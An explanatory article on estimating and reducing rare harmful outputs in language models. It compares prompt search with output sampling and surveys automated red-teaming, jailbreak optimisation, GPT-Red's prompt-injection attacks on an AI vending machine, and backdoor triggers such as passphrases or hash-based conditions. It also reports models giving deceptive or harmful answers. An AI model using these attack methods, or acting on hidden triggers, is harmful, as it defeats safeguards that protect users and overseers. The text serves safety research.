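# Searching for bad inputs versus sampling bad outputs: two routes to reducing harmful behaviour in language models

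## Prompts, outputs and the probability of harm

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text, such as a question, a document or a half-finished conversation, and writes what comes next. ChatGPT and other chatbots run on language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions, follow instructions, decline some requests and avoid abusive or dangerous answers. Because of this training, harmful answers to ordinary questions are now uncommon, but they still occur. A model's wording is partly random, so the same question can get a safe answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next time. To find and remove the remaining failures, researchers can search for questions that lead the model to give harmful answers, or they can take the questions as given and try to draw out the rare harmful answers.

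### How a model produces an output

A prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write, including the user's question, the developer's standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and any text a search tool has fetched. The output is the whole response to that prompt. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary that typically has tens of thousands of entries.

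Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, set out the writing process as a loop. The model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program running the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. The loop ends when the draw is a special end-of-text token, or at a length limit. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens drawn gives the probability of the whole output:

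p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is an output of T tokens, and the bar means "given". For each prompt, a model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers rather than a single answer, and the user sees one sample from it.

A setting called the temperature changes the shape of this distribution. The program divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, lower values concentrate it on the most likely tokens, and higher values flatten it. Suppose an answer can start with only two tokens, one that begins a refusal, with probability 99%, and one that begins a compliant reply, with probability 1%. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the compliant token falls to about 0.01%, and at temperature 2 it rises to about 9%.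 As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%. Sampling draws each token at random from the distribution, while greedy decoding always takes the most likely token and so, in principle, gives the same output every time for the same prompt.

Decoding settings matter for safety. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model on one prompt and saw no harmful outputs at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), which covers seven open models, finds that sampling at high temperature can produce compliance where greedy decoding would have produced a refusal. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that the average rate at which a model flips between refusing and complying is 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Flips should not happen at temperature 0, but small rounding differences in the hardware are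 a common cause. Any risk estimate therefore applies to a model together with its decoding settings, which outside testers cannot always choose. For instance, Claude Sonnet 5 no longer has adjustable sampling parameters, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

### What counts as a bad output

Defining the probability of a bad output requires a judge, which is whatever decides which outputs are bad. Nazeri and colleagues mention a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier (often itself a language model) and a human moderator as possible judges. A reward model is a judge that gives outputs a numerical score instead of classifying them as good or bad. Developers train it on people's preferences between answers, so that better answers get higher scores.

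A threshold turns the number into a verdict. Write r(x, y) for the reward and η for the threshold:

J(x, y) = 1 if r(x, y) < η, and 0 otherwise

An output with J = 1 is bad. If the judge measures harm instead of reward, the inequality is reversed. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use a judge that scores harm from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

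Choosing the threshold below which an output counts as undesirable takes judgement. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) used two reward models, one with scores from about −7 to 7 and the other with scores usually from about −10 to 10. After reading through outputs, they set the thresholds at −5 and −7 respectively. Nonsensical and irrelevant answers also get low rewards, though usually not that low, so higher thresholds would have included many of them. The thresholds they chose left out some undesirable outputs. Angell and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they measured sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They had the judge score coherence as well as sycophancy, and counted an output only if it scored at least 50 out of 100 on both.

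Judges also make mistakes, and when harmful outputs are rare, false alarms can far outnumber them. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000 and the true risk is one in a million, there will be about 100 false alarms for every harmful output. Fixing this requires a better judge or a second check of each flagged output; more testing does not help. Angell and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that a capable enough misaligned system could produce harmful outputs that the judge passes as harmless.

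### Three measures of risk

Query risk is the probability that one output, drawn for one given prompt, is bad. It is the sum of the probabilities of all the bad outputs:

Q(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) · J(x, y)

This quantity has several names. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call it the "elicitation probability" in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, and Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) call it "harmful reachability" in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*. The sum can be carried out in full only in toy cases, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 outputs of just 20 tokens. Zhao and colleagues calculated it exactly for a small model by limiting its outputs to two tokens, which still took around 50,000 evaluations. For realistic outputs, researchers have to estimate it.

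A single greedy output is a poor estimate of how likely a model is to produce harm. Kapoor and colleagues gave four small open models 100 requests for harmful content, and the greedy output was harmless every time. They then followed the most likely continuations of each prompt as a branching tree and added up the probability of the branches that ended in harm. The total was 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. A test based on greedy outputs would have rated these models equally safe. The totals leave out any harm in the unlikely branches, which the method discards, so with the same judge the full figures can only be higher.

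Population risk is query risk averaged over a stated distribution of prompts D:

R(D) = E_{x∼D}[Q(x)]

In practice, the prompt distribution that matters most is what users actually send. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used something close to this distribution in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, had a new model write the next response, and had a judge grade it. One response per conversation is enough to estimate the population risk, because averaging over many conversations smooths out the randomness in the responses along with the variety in the prompts. But a single response gives almost no information about the query risk of a particular prompt. The estimate also applies only to the traffic sampled, because a change in what people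 ask can change the population risk even if the model stays the same.

Worst-case risk is the highest query risk over a stated set of prompts S:

W(S) = max_{x∈S} Q(x)

Kapoor and colleagues take S to be the prompts that an attacker has tried within a given budget, while Jones and colleagues take it to be a number of prompts drawn from a distribution. Researchers have to state which set they used because adding prompts can raise the maximum but never lower it. If S contained every possible text, W(S) would probably be close to 1 for any model that can repeat a passage on request, so it would no longer distinguish between models.

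Two models can have the same population risk but very different worst-case risks. Suppose there are a million equally common prompts. Model A always gives a bad output to one of them and never to the rest, while model B has a query risk of one in a million on every prompt. Both have a population risk of one in a million. But model A's worst-case risk is 1, and anyone who learns which prompt triggers the bad output can produce the harm whenever they want. Model B's worst-case risk is only one in a million, and no prompt in the set is more useful to an attacker than any other.

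### Why small probabilities matter

One in a million sounds negligible, and for a single conversation it may be. Suppose each output is bad with probability p, independently of the others. All n outputs are then good with probability (1−p)^n, so the chance of at least one bad output is

1 − (1 − p)^n

and the expected number of bad outputs is np. For p equal to one in a million this gives:

| Outputs drawn | Expected bad outputs | Chance of at least one |
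|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |

If each output has a one-in-a-million chance of being bad, a million outputs will contain one bad output on average, but 37% of such runs will contain none and some will contain two or three. Angell and colleagues use the same example and approximate the chance of at least one bad output by np, the number of outputs times the chance that each is bad. That would make the chance 1 here, but the approximation is good only when np is well below 1.

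Prompts differ in risk, of course. For a particular list of prompts, each answered once, Jones and colleagues replace the power by a product:

1 − (1 − Q(x₁)) × (1 − Q(x₂)) × … × (1 − Q(x_n))

If every term is equal, this reduces to the simpler formula. If the same average risk is spread unevenly over the list, the chance of at least one bad output is higher. If each of the million prompts is used once, model A is certain to produce a bad output, while model B has a 63% chance of producing at least one.

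By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that volume, a population risk of one in a million means about 2,500 bad outputs a day, or one every 35 seconds. Use has grown since. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, according to the same source, and a year later OpenAI was reporting more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026).

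Tests are much smaller than this, so a test that finds no failures is good evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) drew about 100,000 responses from each of several OpenAI models. They calculate that a behaviour needs a true rate of roughly 0.003%, or three in 100,000, to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size. By the same formula, a one-in-a-million failure would have less than a 10% chance of appearing. Williams and colleagues note that their own method has the same limit, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

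### How training on feedback changes the probabilities

Developers lower these risks mostly by further training, much of it reinforcement learning from feedback. In the simple version that Zhao and colleagues describe, the training program picks a prompt from a collection, samples several outputs from the current model and has a reward model score them. It then adjusts the model's weights to make outputs with above-average scores more probable and those with below-average scores less probable, in proportion to how far each score is from the average. It repeats this with other prompts for many thousands of rounds. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which helps keep the writing fluent and stops the model from settling on a few high-scoring phrases.

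This procedure directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when that output is sampled. An unsampled output may still become rarer, either because other outputs have gained probability and the total must remain one, or because the model generalises from a similar output that was sampled. But as training succeeds, the samples contain fewer bad outputs to learn from. Zhao and colleagues trained on 20,000 prompts. At one output per prompt, a full pass through them has about a 2% chance of sampling a one-in-a-million failure.

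Waiting for rare failures to appear is therefore slow for both testing and training, so they have to be searched for deliberately. The probability of a particular bad event is the probability that the prompt x arrives, D(x), multiplied by the probability that the model then samples the output y, p(y | x). Both factors can be small, and a search can target either. With limited time and computing, should one search for the prompt or the output?

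## What each route holds fixed and what it varies

Input search holds the model fixed and varies the prompt. A person or program tries one prompt after another, looking for those with a high query risk Q(x), and usually draws only one or a few outputs for each. Output sampling holds both the model and the prompt fixed and varies the output. The prompt comes from elsewhere, such as a log of user questions, and the tester draws outputs until bad ones appear, or uses a sampler that favours bad ones. Neither route changes the model, but developers may later train it on the failures found.

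### Where researchers draw the line

Zhao and colleagues use this division to distinguish their method from adversarial attacks. An attack looks for a prompt that makes bad outputs more likely, while their method samples low-reward outputs for whatever prompt it is given. Developers choose the prompts separately, and can supply adversarial ones if they are worried about attackers or ordinary questions if they are worried about accidents in normal use. Zhao and colleagues trained on a mixture. Because the method can also use prompts that an attack has already found, they regard it as a complement to adversarial training, in which developers train a model to behave well on such prompts.

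Angell and colleagues describe safety evaluation as varying along two axes, the inputs that elicit harmful outputs and the outputs a model gives to any one input. They argue that most earlier evaluations explore the inputs but sample very few outputs for each, which can make a model look safer than it is. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, describe "input-space" and "output-space" search as complementary. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, add that observing a failure on a prompt does not by itself show how often the model fails on it.

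### One distribution behind both routes

Suppose someone recorded every exchange between a model and its users and kept only the bad ones. The pairs of prompt and output left in the file would follow the distribution

P(x, y | bad) = D(x) × p(y | x) × J(x, y) / R(D)

Dividing by the population risk R(D) makes the probabilities add up to one. In *PosteriorBench*, a benchmark for methods that sample rare behaviours, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out that testers can work with this joint distribution if they have a second model to simulate users. Samples from it show which prompts trigger the behaviour and what the behaviour looks like.

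The joint distribution is a product of two simpler ones. Each prompt's share of all harm is

P(x | bad) = D(x) × Q(x) / R(D)

and the bad outputs for that prompt follow

P(y | x, bad) = p(y | x) × J(x, y) / Q(x)

Multiplying P(x | bad) by P(y | x, bad) cancels Q(x) and gives back the joint distribution. Output sampling draws from P(y | x, bad), which is the low-reward distribution for a yes/no judge. Xun and colleagues call it the behaviour posterior. Input search looks for prompts with a high Q(x), which is one factor in the formula for P(x | bad). Many versions ignore D(x), so they can return prompts that no user would send.

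The two routes differ in what a user can control, although mathematically output sampling is also a search over inputs. As Hilton (2025) points out in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on research at the Alignment Research Center, a model that samples is equivalent to a deterministic model with some random bits added to its input. Once those bits are known, the prompt and the bits together determine the output. A user can choose the prompt, send it again and share it with other people, but normally cannot choose the random bits. An attacker can therefore make use of a prompt with a query risk of 0.5, but cannot deliberately repeat an unlucky draw on a safe prompt.

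### Finding an extreme case or drawing typical ones

The usual contrast between the routes also mixes in the separate question of whether the tester is looking for one extreme case or a representative collection. Testers can sample prompts and optimise outputs, but accounts of input search tend to be about finding the worst prompt, and accounts of output sampling about drawing bad outputs in proportion to their probability.

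Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars already treat these questions separately. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists three tasks. Falsification means finding any disturbance that makes the system break its specification, most-likely failure analysis means finding the most probable disturbance that does so, and failure probability estimation means estimating how often the system will fail. A method that does well on one task may not help with the others. Falsification methods tend to converge on a single kind of failure, according to *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023). In robotics, *RADIUM* (2024) samples failures, weighting each by the prior probability of its disturbance and the severity of the result. It reports a more diverse set of failures than a search for the extreme case.

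Applied to language models, the two distinctions give four combinations:

| | Optimisation | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts** | Find the prompt with the highest Q(x) | Draw prompts in proportion to D(x) × Q(x) |
| **Outputs for a fixed prompt** | Find the most probable bad output, or the one with the worst score | Draw outputs in proportion to p(y \| x) × J(x, y) |

Sampling prompts is a less common form of attack than optimising them. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) trains a model to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, which is high for effective attacks. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* trains models to imitate the distribution of prompts given that a chosen behaviour occurs. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) describe this family of methods as prone to unstable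 training and to mode collapse, where the sampler keeps returning to a few prompts. A collapsed sampler is not much better than an optimiser at showing the range of failures.

Sampled prompts also mean little without a statement of what D is. A sampler that favours effective attacks, without reference to real traffic, shows the variety of attacks but not how much of the harm each one causes. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) defines an explicit reference distribution over prompts and estimates the probability of severe behaviour under it. This gives the estimate a definite meaning, but it applies to real users only as far as the reference distribution resembles their prompts.

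The least familiar combination is optimising the output. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) fixes a prompt and a decoding strategy and asks whether any bad output has a likelihood above a set threshold. With unlimited computing, an exhaustive search would answer this. A "yes" shows that at least one such output exists, but it doesn't give the query risk, which is the total probability of all bad outputs. Suppose the most probable bad output has probability 10⁻⁷, and 10,000 other bad outputs have probability 10⁻¹⁰ each. The others add up to 10⁻⁶, so the most probable bad output accounts for only 9% of the query risk.

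*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) applied beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps only the highest-scoring ones at each step, to inputs and outputs separately. One search added text to a simulated user's messages, and the other wrote the replies of the model under test, Qwen3.5-4B. A judge rated how strongly the model encouraged self-harm across 100 scenarios. At about the same running time, the average rating was 32% when searching inputs and 51% when searching outputs. The two searches used different scoring signals, so this gap can't be attributed solely to the choice between inputs and outputs. Running each scenario eight times without any search and keeping the worst conversation also gave 51%, and the model assigned those replies higher probability than the ones beam search had written.

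Optimisation and sampling are two ends of a scale. Besides the yes/no version, Zhao and colleagues define a low-reward distribution that multiplies each output's probability by e^(−βr), where r is the reward and β is a number the researcher sets. At β = 0 this is the model's ordinary distribution. As β grows, low-reward outputs become more probable, and in the limit only the output with the lowest reward is left, however improbable it was originally. If a good output has reward 5 and probability 99.9%, and a bad one has reward −5 and probability 0.1%, the bad output's probability rises to about 96% at β = 1. Methods that sample prompts have similar settings, and *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* reports that it is hard in practice to choose values that balance effectiveness against diversity.

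### A worked example with three prompts

Imagine a service that receives only three prompts. The contributions in the table are each prompt's share of traffic multiplied by its query risk.

| Prompt | Share of traffic | Query risk | Bad outputs per million exchanges | Share of all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.000001 | 0.9 | 6% |
| B | 9.999% | 0.0001 | 10.0 | 63% |
| C | 0.001% | 0.5 | 5.0 | 31% |
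| All | 100% | | 15.9 | 100% |

The population risk is 15.9 in a million, or 1.59 × 10⁻⁵. A search for the highest query risk returns C, which is 5,000 times as risky as B. Finding C matters because it causes almost a third of the harm and gives an attacker a 50% chance of success. But if the developers fix only C, 69% of the harm remains, nearly all of it from B. A search for the worst prompt favours C over B while C is available.

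Output sampling has the opposite weakness, since it can miss rare prompts. If the testers draw 1,000 prompts from the traffic, they will get about 900 copies of A and 100 of B, and there is a 99% chance that C is missing. A good sampler would then produce plenty of bad outputs for A and B and correctly show that B is riskier. Without C, however, the testers would put the population risk at about 10.9 in a million, which is 31% too low, and drawing more outputs for the same prompts would not correct it. Hand-picked prompts distort the estimate in a different way. OpenAI notes that evaluation prompts usually target particular misbehaviours and favour contexts where they have occurred before, so failure rates on them may be a poor guide to the rest of the traffic.

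Sampling from the joint distribution would give a balanced picture of the failures, with about 63 of every 100 coming from B, 31 from C and 6 from A. Sampling ordinary traffic achieves this, but it takes about 63,000 exchanges per failure.

These shares hold only while the traffic stays the same. If someone publishes C and it grows to 1% of the traffic, C alone will produce 5,000 bad outputs per million exchanges, and the population risk will be about 315 times what it was, with no change in the model. Even if every user sent B, the risk would rise only to 100 in a million, about six times the original figure. Hilton gives such shifts as the main reason for studying tiny probabilities, because a change in the inputs can make a rare failure much more common.

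How much C matters therefore depends on whether other users are likely to send it or something similar. A strange string of characters will stay rare unless attackers share it, but if C is one example of a kind of question, other users will ask similar ones. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looks for the second kind of failure by searching over categories of questions, such as questions in Chinese about family roles. The researchers sample many realistic questions from a category, collect the model's answers and score the category by how badly, on average, the answers break a stated principle. In effect, they optimise over small prompt distributions instead of single prompts. A high-scoring category can still be a small part of the traffic, but a new question from it is likely to cause the same kind of failure.

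### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose a model always misbehaves when the prompt contains a certain passphrase, and never otherwise. On any prompt without the passphrase, even a perfect output sampler finds nothing, because Q(x) is zero and the low-reward distribution does not exist. A real model usually gives every token some probability, so Q(x) might be 10⁻⁴⁰ instead of zero, but a bad output sampled from such a prompt would not help identify the passphrase. Finding the failure requires searching over prompts, and even that search may have nothing to guide it, because a wrong guess may give no sign of being close.

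Hilton's version is a model that works out the current year from whatever it reads and behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model would probably notice other details that do not fit. A trigger based on a cryptographic hash function is harder to find. The function turns a text into a string of bits that is quick to compute but very hard to work back from. If the model misbehaves on any text whose hash starts with 64 zeros, finding one by guessing takes about 18 billion billion attempts on average. Hilton suggests that testers stop looking for the exact trigger and instead write down a distribution of prompts broad enough to contain it, for example by randomising the details they cannot fake convincingly. They would then estimate the probability of misbehaviour by examining the model's internal structure.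 As of October 2025, Hilton's group had not yet shown that this works on realistic language models.

In the opposite case from earlier, the model misbehaves once in a million outputs on every prompt. Input search can't find a worse prompt, because all prompts are equally risky. A program that tried enough prompts with one output each would eventually report a "successful" one, but that prompt would produce bad behaviour again only one time in a million. Output sampling can measure the risk using any prompt, although a tester would have to repeat the measurement on several prompts to learn that the risk is the same everywhere.

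Some attacks randomly reword a request many times and draw one output for each wording. This varies both the prompt and the output, and researchers disagree about how to classify it. Angell and colleagues list Best-of-N jailbreaking, the best-known of these attacks, with the searches over inputs. Skapars and Manino list it with the output-side methods because they attribute its success almost entirely to the number of draws. Researchers cannot settle this from the success rate alone, because an average rate of 1% could mean that every wording has a query risk of 1%, or that 1% of wordings always work and the rest never do. To tell these apart, a tester has to draw again from a wording that worked. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) did this in *WeirdChat*, a catalogue of more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models. They found prompts by automated search,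 then drew many new responses to estimate how often each behaviour occurred. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of responses and others consistently.

Changing the decoding settings leaves the prompt alone but changes p(y | x), and with it the query risk. Hajra and colleagues drew 64 outputs per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of harmful requests. The share of prompts with at least one unsafe output rose steadily with temperature. It also rose with top-p, a setting that restricts each draw to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. If users can use the new settings, the higher rate is a risk they face. If they cannot, the altered model is only a proposal, a second sampler that produces bad outputs more often, and each output needs an importance weight to bring the estimate back to the deployed settings. In the earlier example, the answer starts with a compliant token 1% of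 the time at temperature 1 and about 9% of the time at temperature 2, so each compliant start drawn at temperature 2 counts as about 0.11 of one. If the deployed system uses a low top-p that rules out the compliant token, the weight is zero.

Inputs and outputs are hardest to separate in conversations, because each output becomes part of the next prompt. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of agreeing in its first reply to play a dangerous role. Its second reply is harmful 10% of the time if it agreed and one time in a million if it didn't. The overall chance of harm in the second reply is then about 1.01 in 10,000, and 99% of that comes from conversations in which the model first agreed. A tester who writes the whole opening by hand, including the model's agreement, would record a dangerous prompt, while one who writes only the user's first message and samples from there would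 record the same conversation as a rare output.

The way to keep the accounts straight is to ask who wrote each piece of text. Angell and colleagues do this in a proposed extension of their method to conversations, which they have not yet tested. A simulated user writes the user's messages x₁, x₂ and so on, while a proposal q writes the replies y₁, y₂ and so on in place of the model under test. The importance weight of the conversation is the product, over all the replies, of

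p(y_t | x₁, y₁, …, x_t) / q(y_t | x₁, y₁, …, x_t)

The user's messages drop out of the weight because the same simulated user writes them whichever model is replying. Agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands and reading the results, fit the same scheme. Yang and colleagues fix the agent's starting input and study rare sequences of its actions, such as one that deletes a company's live database. The web pages and error messages that the agent reads along the way come from outside, so they count as prompts. An attacker who plants text in one of those pages is therefore choosing part of a later prompt. Testers can also vary both the user's messages and the replies in one conversation. Skapars and Manino do this over three turns, using a model to rewrite the user's messages after each scored attempt and a sampler to bias the replies towards the behaviour under study.

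## Searching for prompts that make a fixed model misbehave

In most automatic prompt searches, a program proposes a prompt, the model under test writes an output, a judge scores it, and the program uses the score to choose its next prompt. The program repeats this until it has found enough bad outputs or used up its budget. Researchers call this automated red-teaming, after exercises in which part of an organisation plays the attacker.

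The loop is useful even without the last step. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tested a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind chatbot. A second language model wrote half a million questions, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7%, as offensive. Asking many plausible questions is enough to find failures that are this common, but the program has to learn from its attempts when failures are much rarer.

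### Three ways to improve a prompt

Gradient-guided search changes the tokens of the prompt directly. Its objective is usually a stand-in for harm, namely the probability that the model opens its answer with a fixed phrase of agreement, because a model that starts by agreeing tends to carry on. If y* is that opening, the search looks for

x* = argmax_x log p(y* | x)

The program uses the model's weights to estimate which token changes would raise this probability, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and starts again. The estimates are rough because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Some researchers had reported that automatic search produced no reliable attacks. Then, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used it to get Vicuna, a small open model, to comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests. Their prompts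 also worked on models the search had never used, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude.

Reinforcement learning moves the search into a second model that writes the prompts. Training makes a prompt more probable if the output it produced scored as harmful, so the objective is the average harm score over everything the prompt-writer π produces:

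maximise E_{x∼π, y∼p(·|x)}[h(x, y)]

Here h is the judge's harm score. The method needs only the outputs of the model under test, not its weights. Most of the computation happens up front, and drawing new prompts afterwards takes little. When Perez and colleagues trained their question-writer this way, the share of offensive answers rose from 3.7% to over 40%.

In the third form, a language model reads the failed attempt and the feedback on it, works out what went wrong and writes a revision, all without training. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) splits this job in two, with one session explaining the failure and another writing the next attempt. It reports the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which a method gets at least one bad output within a set number of tries. The rate was 57.3% when outside sessions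 did both jobs. It rose to 63.2% when the model under test explained why the attack had failed, since it still had the full record of what it had read and done. When the model under test also wrote the next attack, the rate fell to 46.2%, partly because it often refused. Each comparison used the same underlying model in every role, so the differences come from how the researchers divided the work between sessions.

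### Searches that collapse onto one pattern

When the search is rewarded only for success, finding a second kind of failure brings no extra reward. In the most successful version that Perez and colleagues trained, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", most of them variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. They had included a penalty for drifting from the prompt-writer's starting distribution, and weakening it led to more offensive answers but less varied questions.

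In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) directly rewarded variety in the prompts. They first sampled 80,000 sentences from GPT-2-xl, an early open model, to see what it tended to write. They then labelled sentences as toxic or not, using an existing toxicity classifier in place of human reviewers, and trained their own classifier on the labels. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train a prompt generator. Its reward combined their classifier's confidence that the output was harmful with the distance between the prompts in each batch, measured in GPT-2-xl's internal representation of them.

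The classifier labelled under 1% of GPT-2-xl's sentences toxic without adversarial prompts and 31% (averaged over two runs) with them. When the researchers removed the diversity reward, the search collapsed onto repetitive prompts made up almost entirely of "would" and "you", and none of the outputs were toxic. Collapse can therefore make a search less successful as well as less varied, probably because a prompt-writer that settles early on one pattern stops trying others, including those that would have worked.

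A search also exploits the judge's mistakes. In a second experiment, Casper and colleagues looked for prompts that made a GPT-3 model state falsehoods. They trained their first judge on an existing collection of true and false claims, and the search found toxic nonsense that this judge reliably classified as false. They then had people label 20,000 of the model's own statements as true, false or neither, and trained a new judge on those labels. This time the search found prompts about US politics, and the answers touched on common subjects of misinformation. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence of misbehaviour until a different judge or a person has checked some of the outputs.

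### The best prompt or a sample of prompts

A search that samples prompts, instead of looking for the single worst one, draws them in proportion to expected harm:

π(x) ∝ r(x)

where r(x) is the average harm score of the outputs for prompt x. With a yes/no judge, r(x) is just the query risk Q(x). As *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) points out, the best prompt is the mode of this distribution, meaning its most probable member. The mode can be very unrepresentative. Suppose one prompt has a query risk of 0.9 and 1,000 others have a query risk of 0.3 each. An optimiser that works perfectly returns the first prompt every time, while a sampler returns it about once in 334 draws and spends the rest on the others.

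Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, and several universities built a sampler of this kind in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. An investigator agent is a model trained to take a description of a behaviour and write prompts that bring it about. Training starts with ordinary pairs of prompt and output in reverse order, so that the investigator learns to guess the prompt from the output. Further training then favours prompts that make a chosen output y more likely, with a bonus for variety, weighted by β₁, and a penalty for unnatural text, weighted by β₂. If both weights equal β, the ideal investigator writes each prompt with probability proportional to

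p(x) × p(y | x)^(1/β)

where p(x) is the probability that the model under test gives to the prompt as a piece of text. At β = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and the investigator draws from the distribution of prompts given that the output was y. As β approaches zero, only the best prompt is left.

In practice, the investigators fell short of this ideal. Some training runs collapsed into mostly asking the model to repeat the desired text, which works but is uninformative. The remedy was to train in rounds, with each round penalising prompts that earlier rounds would probably have written, and to keep all the resulting investigators as a mixture. On 50 harmful requests to Llama-3.1 8B, the first-round investigator and the mixture both had a success rate of 98% with 25 tries per request, but the entropy of their prompts, a measure of variety, was 0.3 for the first-round investigator and 2.1 for the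 mixture.

### Prompt search in 2026

A search gets little feedback when the behaviour it targets is rare. If the model misbehaves once in a million outputs even on a fairly bad prompt, almost every attempt scores zero, and the scores can't distinguish a slightly better prompt from a useless one. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce describes a search that instead tries to increase a lower bound on the model's tendency towards the behaviour. A separate proposal model helps to compute this bound, which changes more smoothly than a count of bad outputs.

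OpenAI used far more computing power. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a prompt-writing agent trained on a scale similar to the company's large reinforcement-learning runs for its main models. It mostly looks for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. In each round, the training program picks a task for the model under test, a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as one web page or email, and a goal for the attack. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the model, reads the transcript and revises the draft until it is ready to submit a final version. It earns a reward if a valid attack succeeds and nothing if the attack breaks the rules, while the model under test earns a reward for resisting and finishing its original task. Both then train on the result, so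 the model under test stays fixed only while GPT-Red is attacking it.

Collapse recurred at this scale, with the attacker often settling on a narrow class of strategies in early runs against a single opponent. Training it against many models with different strengths made it look for each one's particular weaknesses, and attacks that worked on one model did not always work on the others.

GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a 2025 public competition and found more successful attacks than the human competitors had. OpenAI also tried it on an AI-run vending machine in its office, after letting it practise on a simulation. GPT-Red got the machine to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

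### What a found prompt reveals

A prompt found by search shows where a model fails, and anyone with access to the model can check the failure by rerunning the prompt. If the judge gives a graded score, the search can also show how badly the model fails. For example, Rahn and colleagues found a high-scoring category of questions that asked for business ideas in the grey market for cars, where trade is unofficial but legal. Claude Opus 4.1 suggested felonies such as staging accidents for insurance money.

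Few testers would have thought to include that question, and even fewer would have asked for an essay about the Spring Festival to check whether a model claims to be human. Yet Claude Sonnet 4 responded to such requests by describing childhood memories of China as its own. Searching worked much better than trying categories at random. With the same budget of 102,400 queries to Llama-3.1-8B, the worst category that random sampling found for statements favouring AI supremacy scored 2.9 on average, while the best search found one that scored 11.7.

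One of the stranger attacks GPT-Red discovered was to plant text that the model under test mistook for its own earlier reasoning. Attacks of this type appeared only late in training, after the models had learned to resist simpler ones. A list of test prompts written in advance cannot adapt as a model's resistance improves.

### A found prompt and how often it occurs

Critics of prompt search object that many searches ignore how often anyone would send the prompts they find, so finding a prompt doesn't show how likely it is to occur. Rahn and colleagues search over categories instead of optimising single prompts because, they argue, such optimisation produces highly tuned prompts that are unlikely to appear even in a large deployment.

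Another remedy is to include likelihood in the objective. In *ASTPrompter*, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) rewarded a prompt-writer for harmful outputs and also for prompts to which the model under test assigned high probability. By changing the weight on likelihood, they could trade success against naturalness. When the weight was zero, the prompts became less natural, even though natural prompts had tended to produce harmful text more often. This remedy is limited because the probability a language model assigns to a text is only a rough guide to what users will send.

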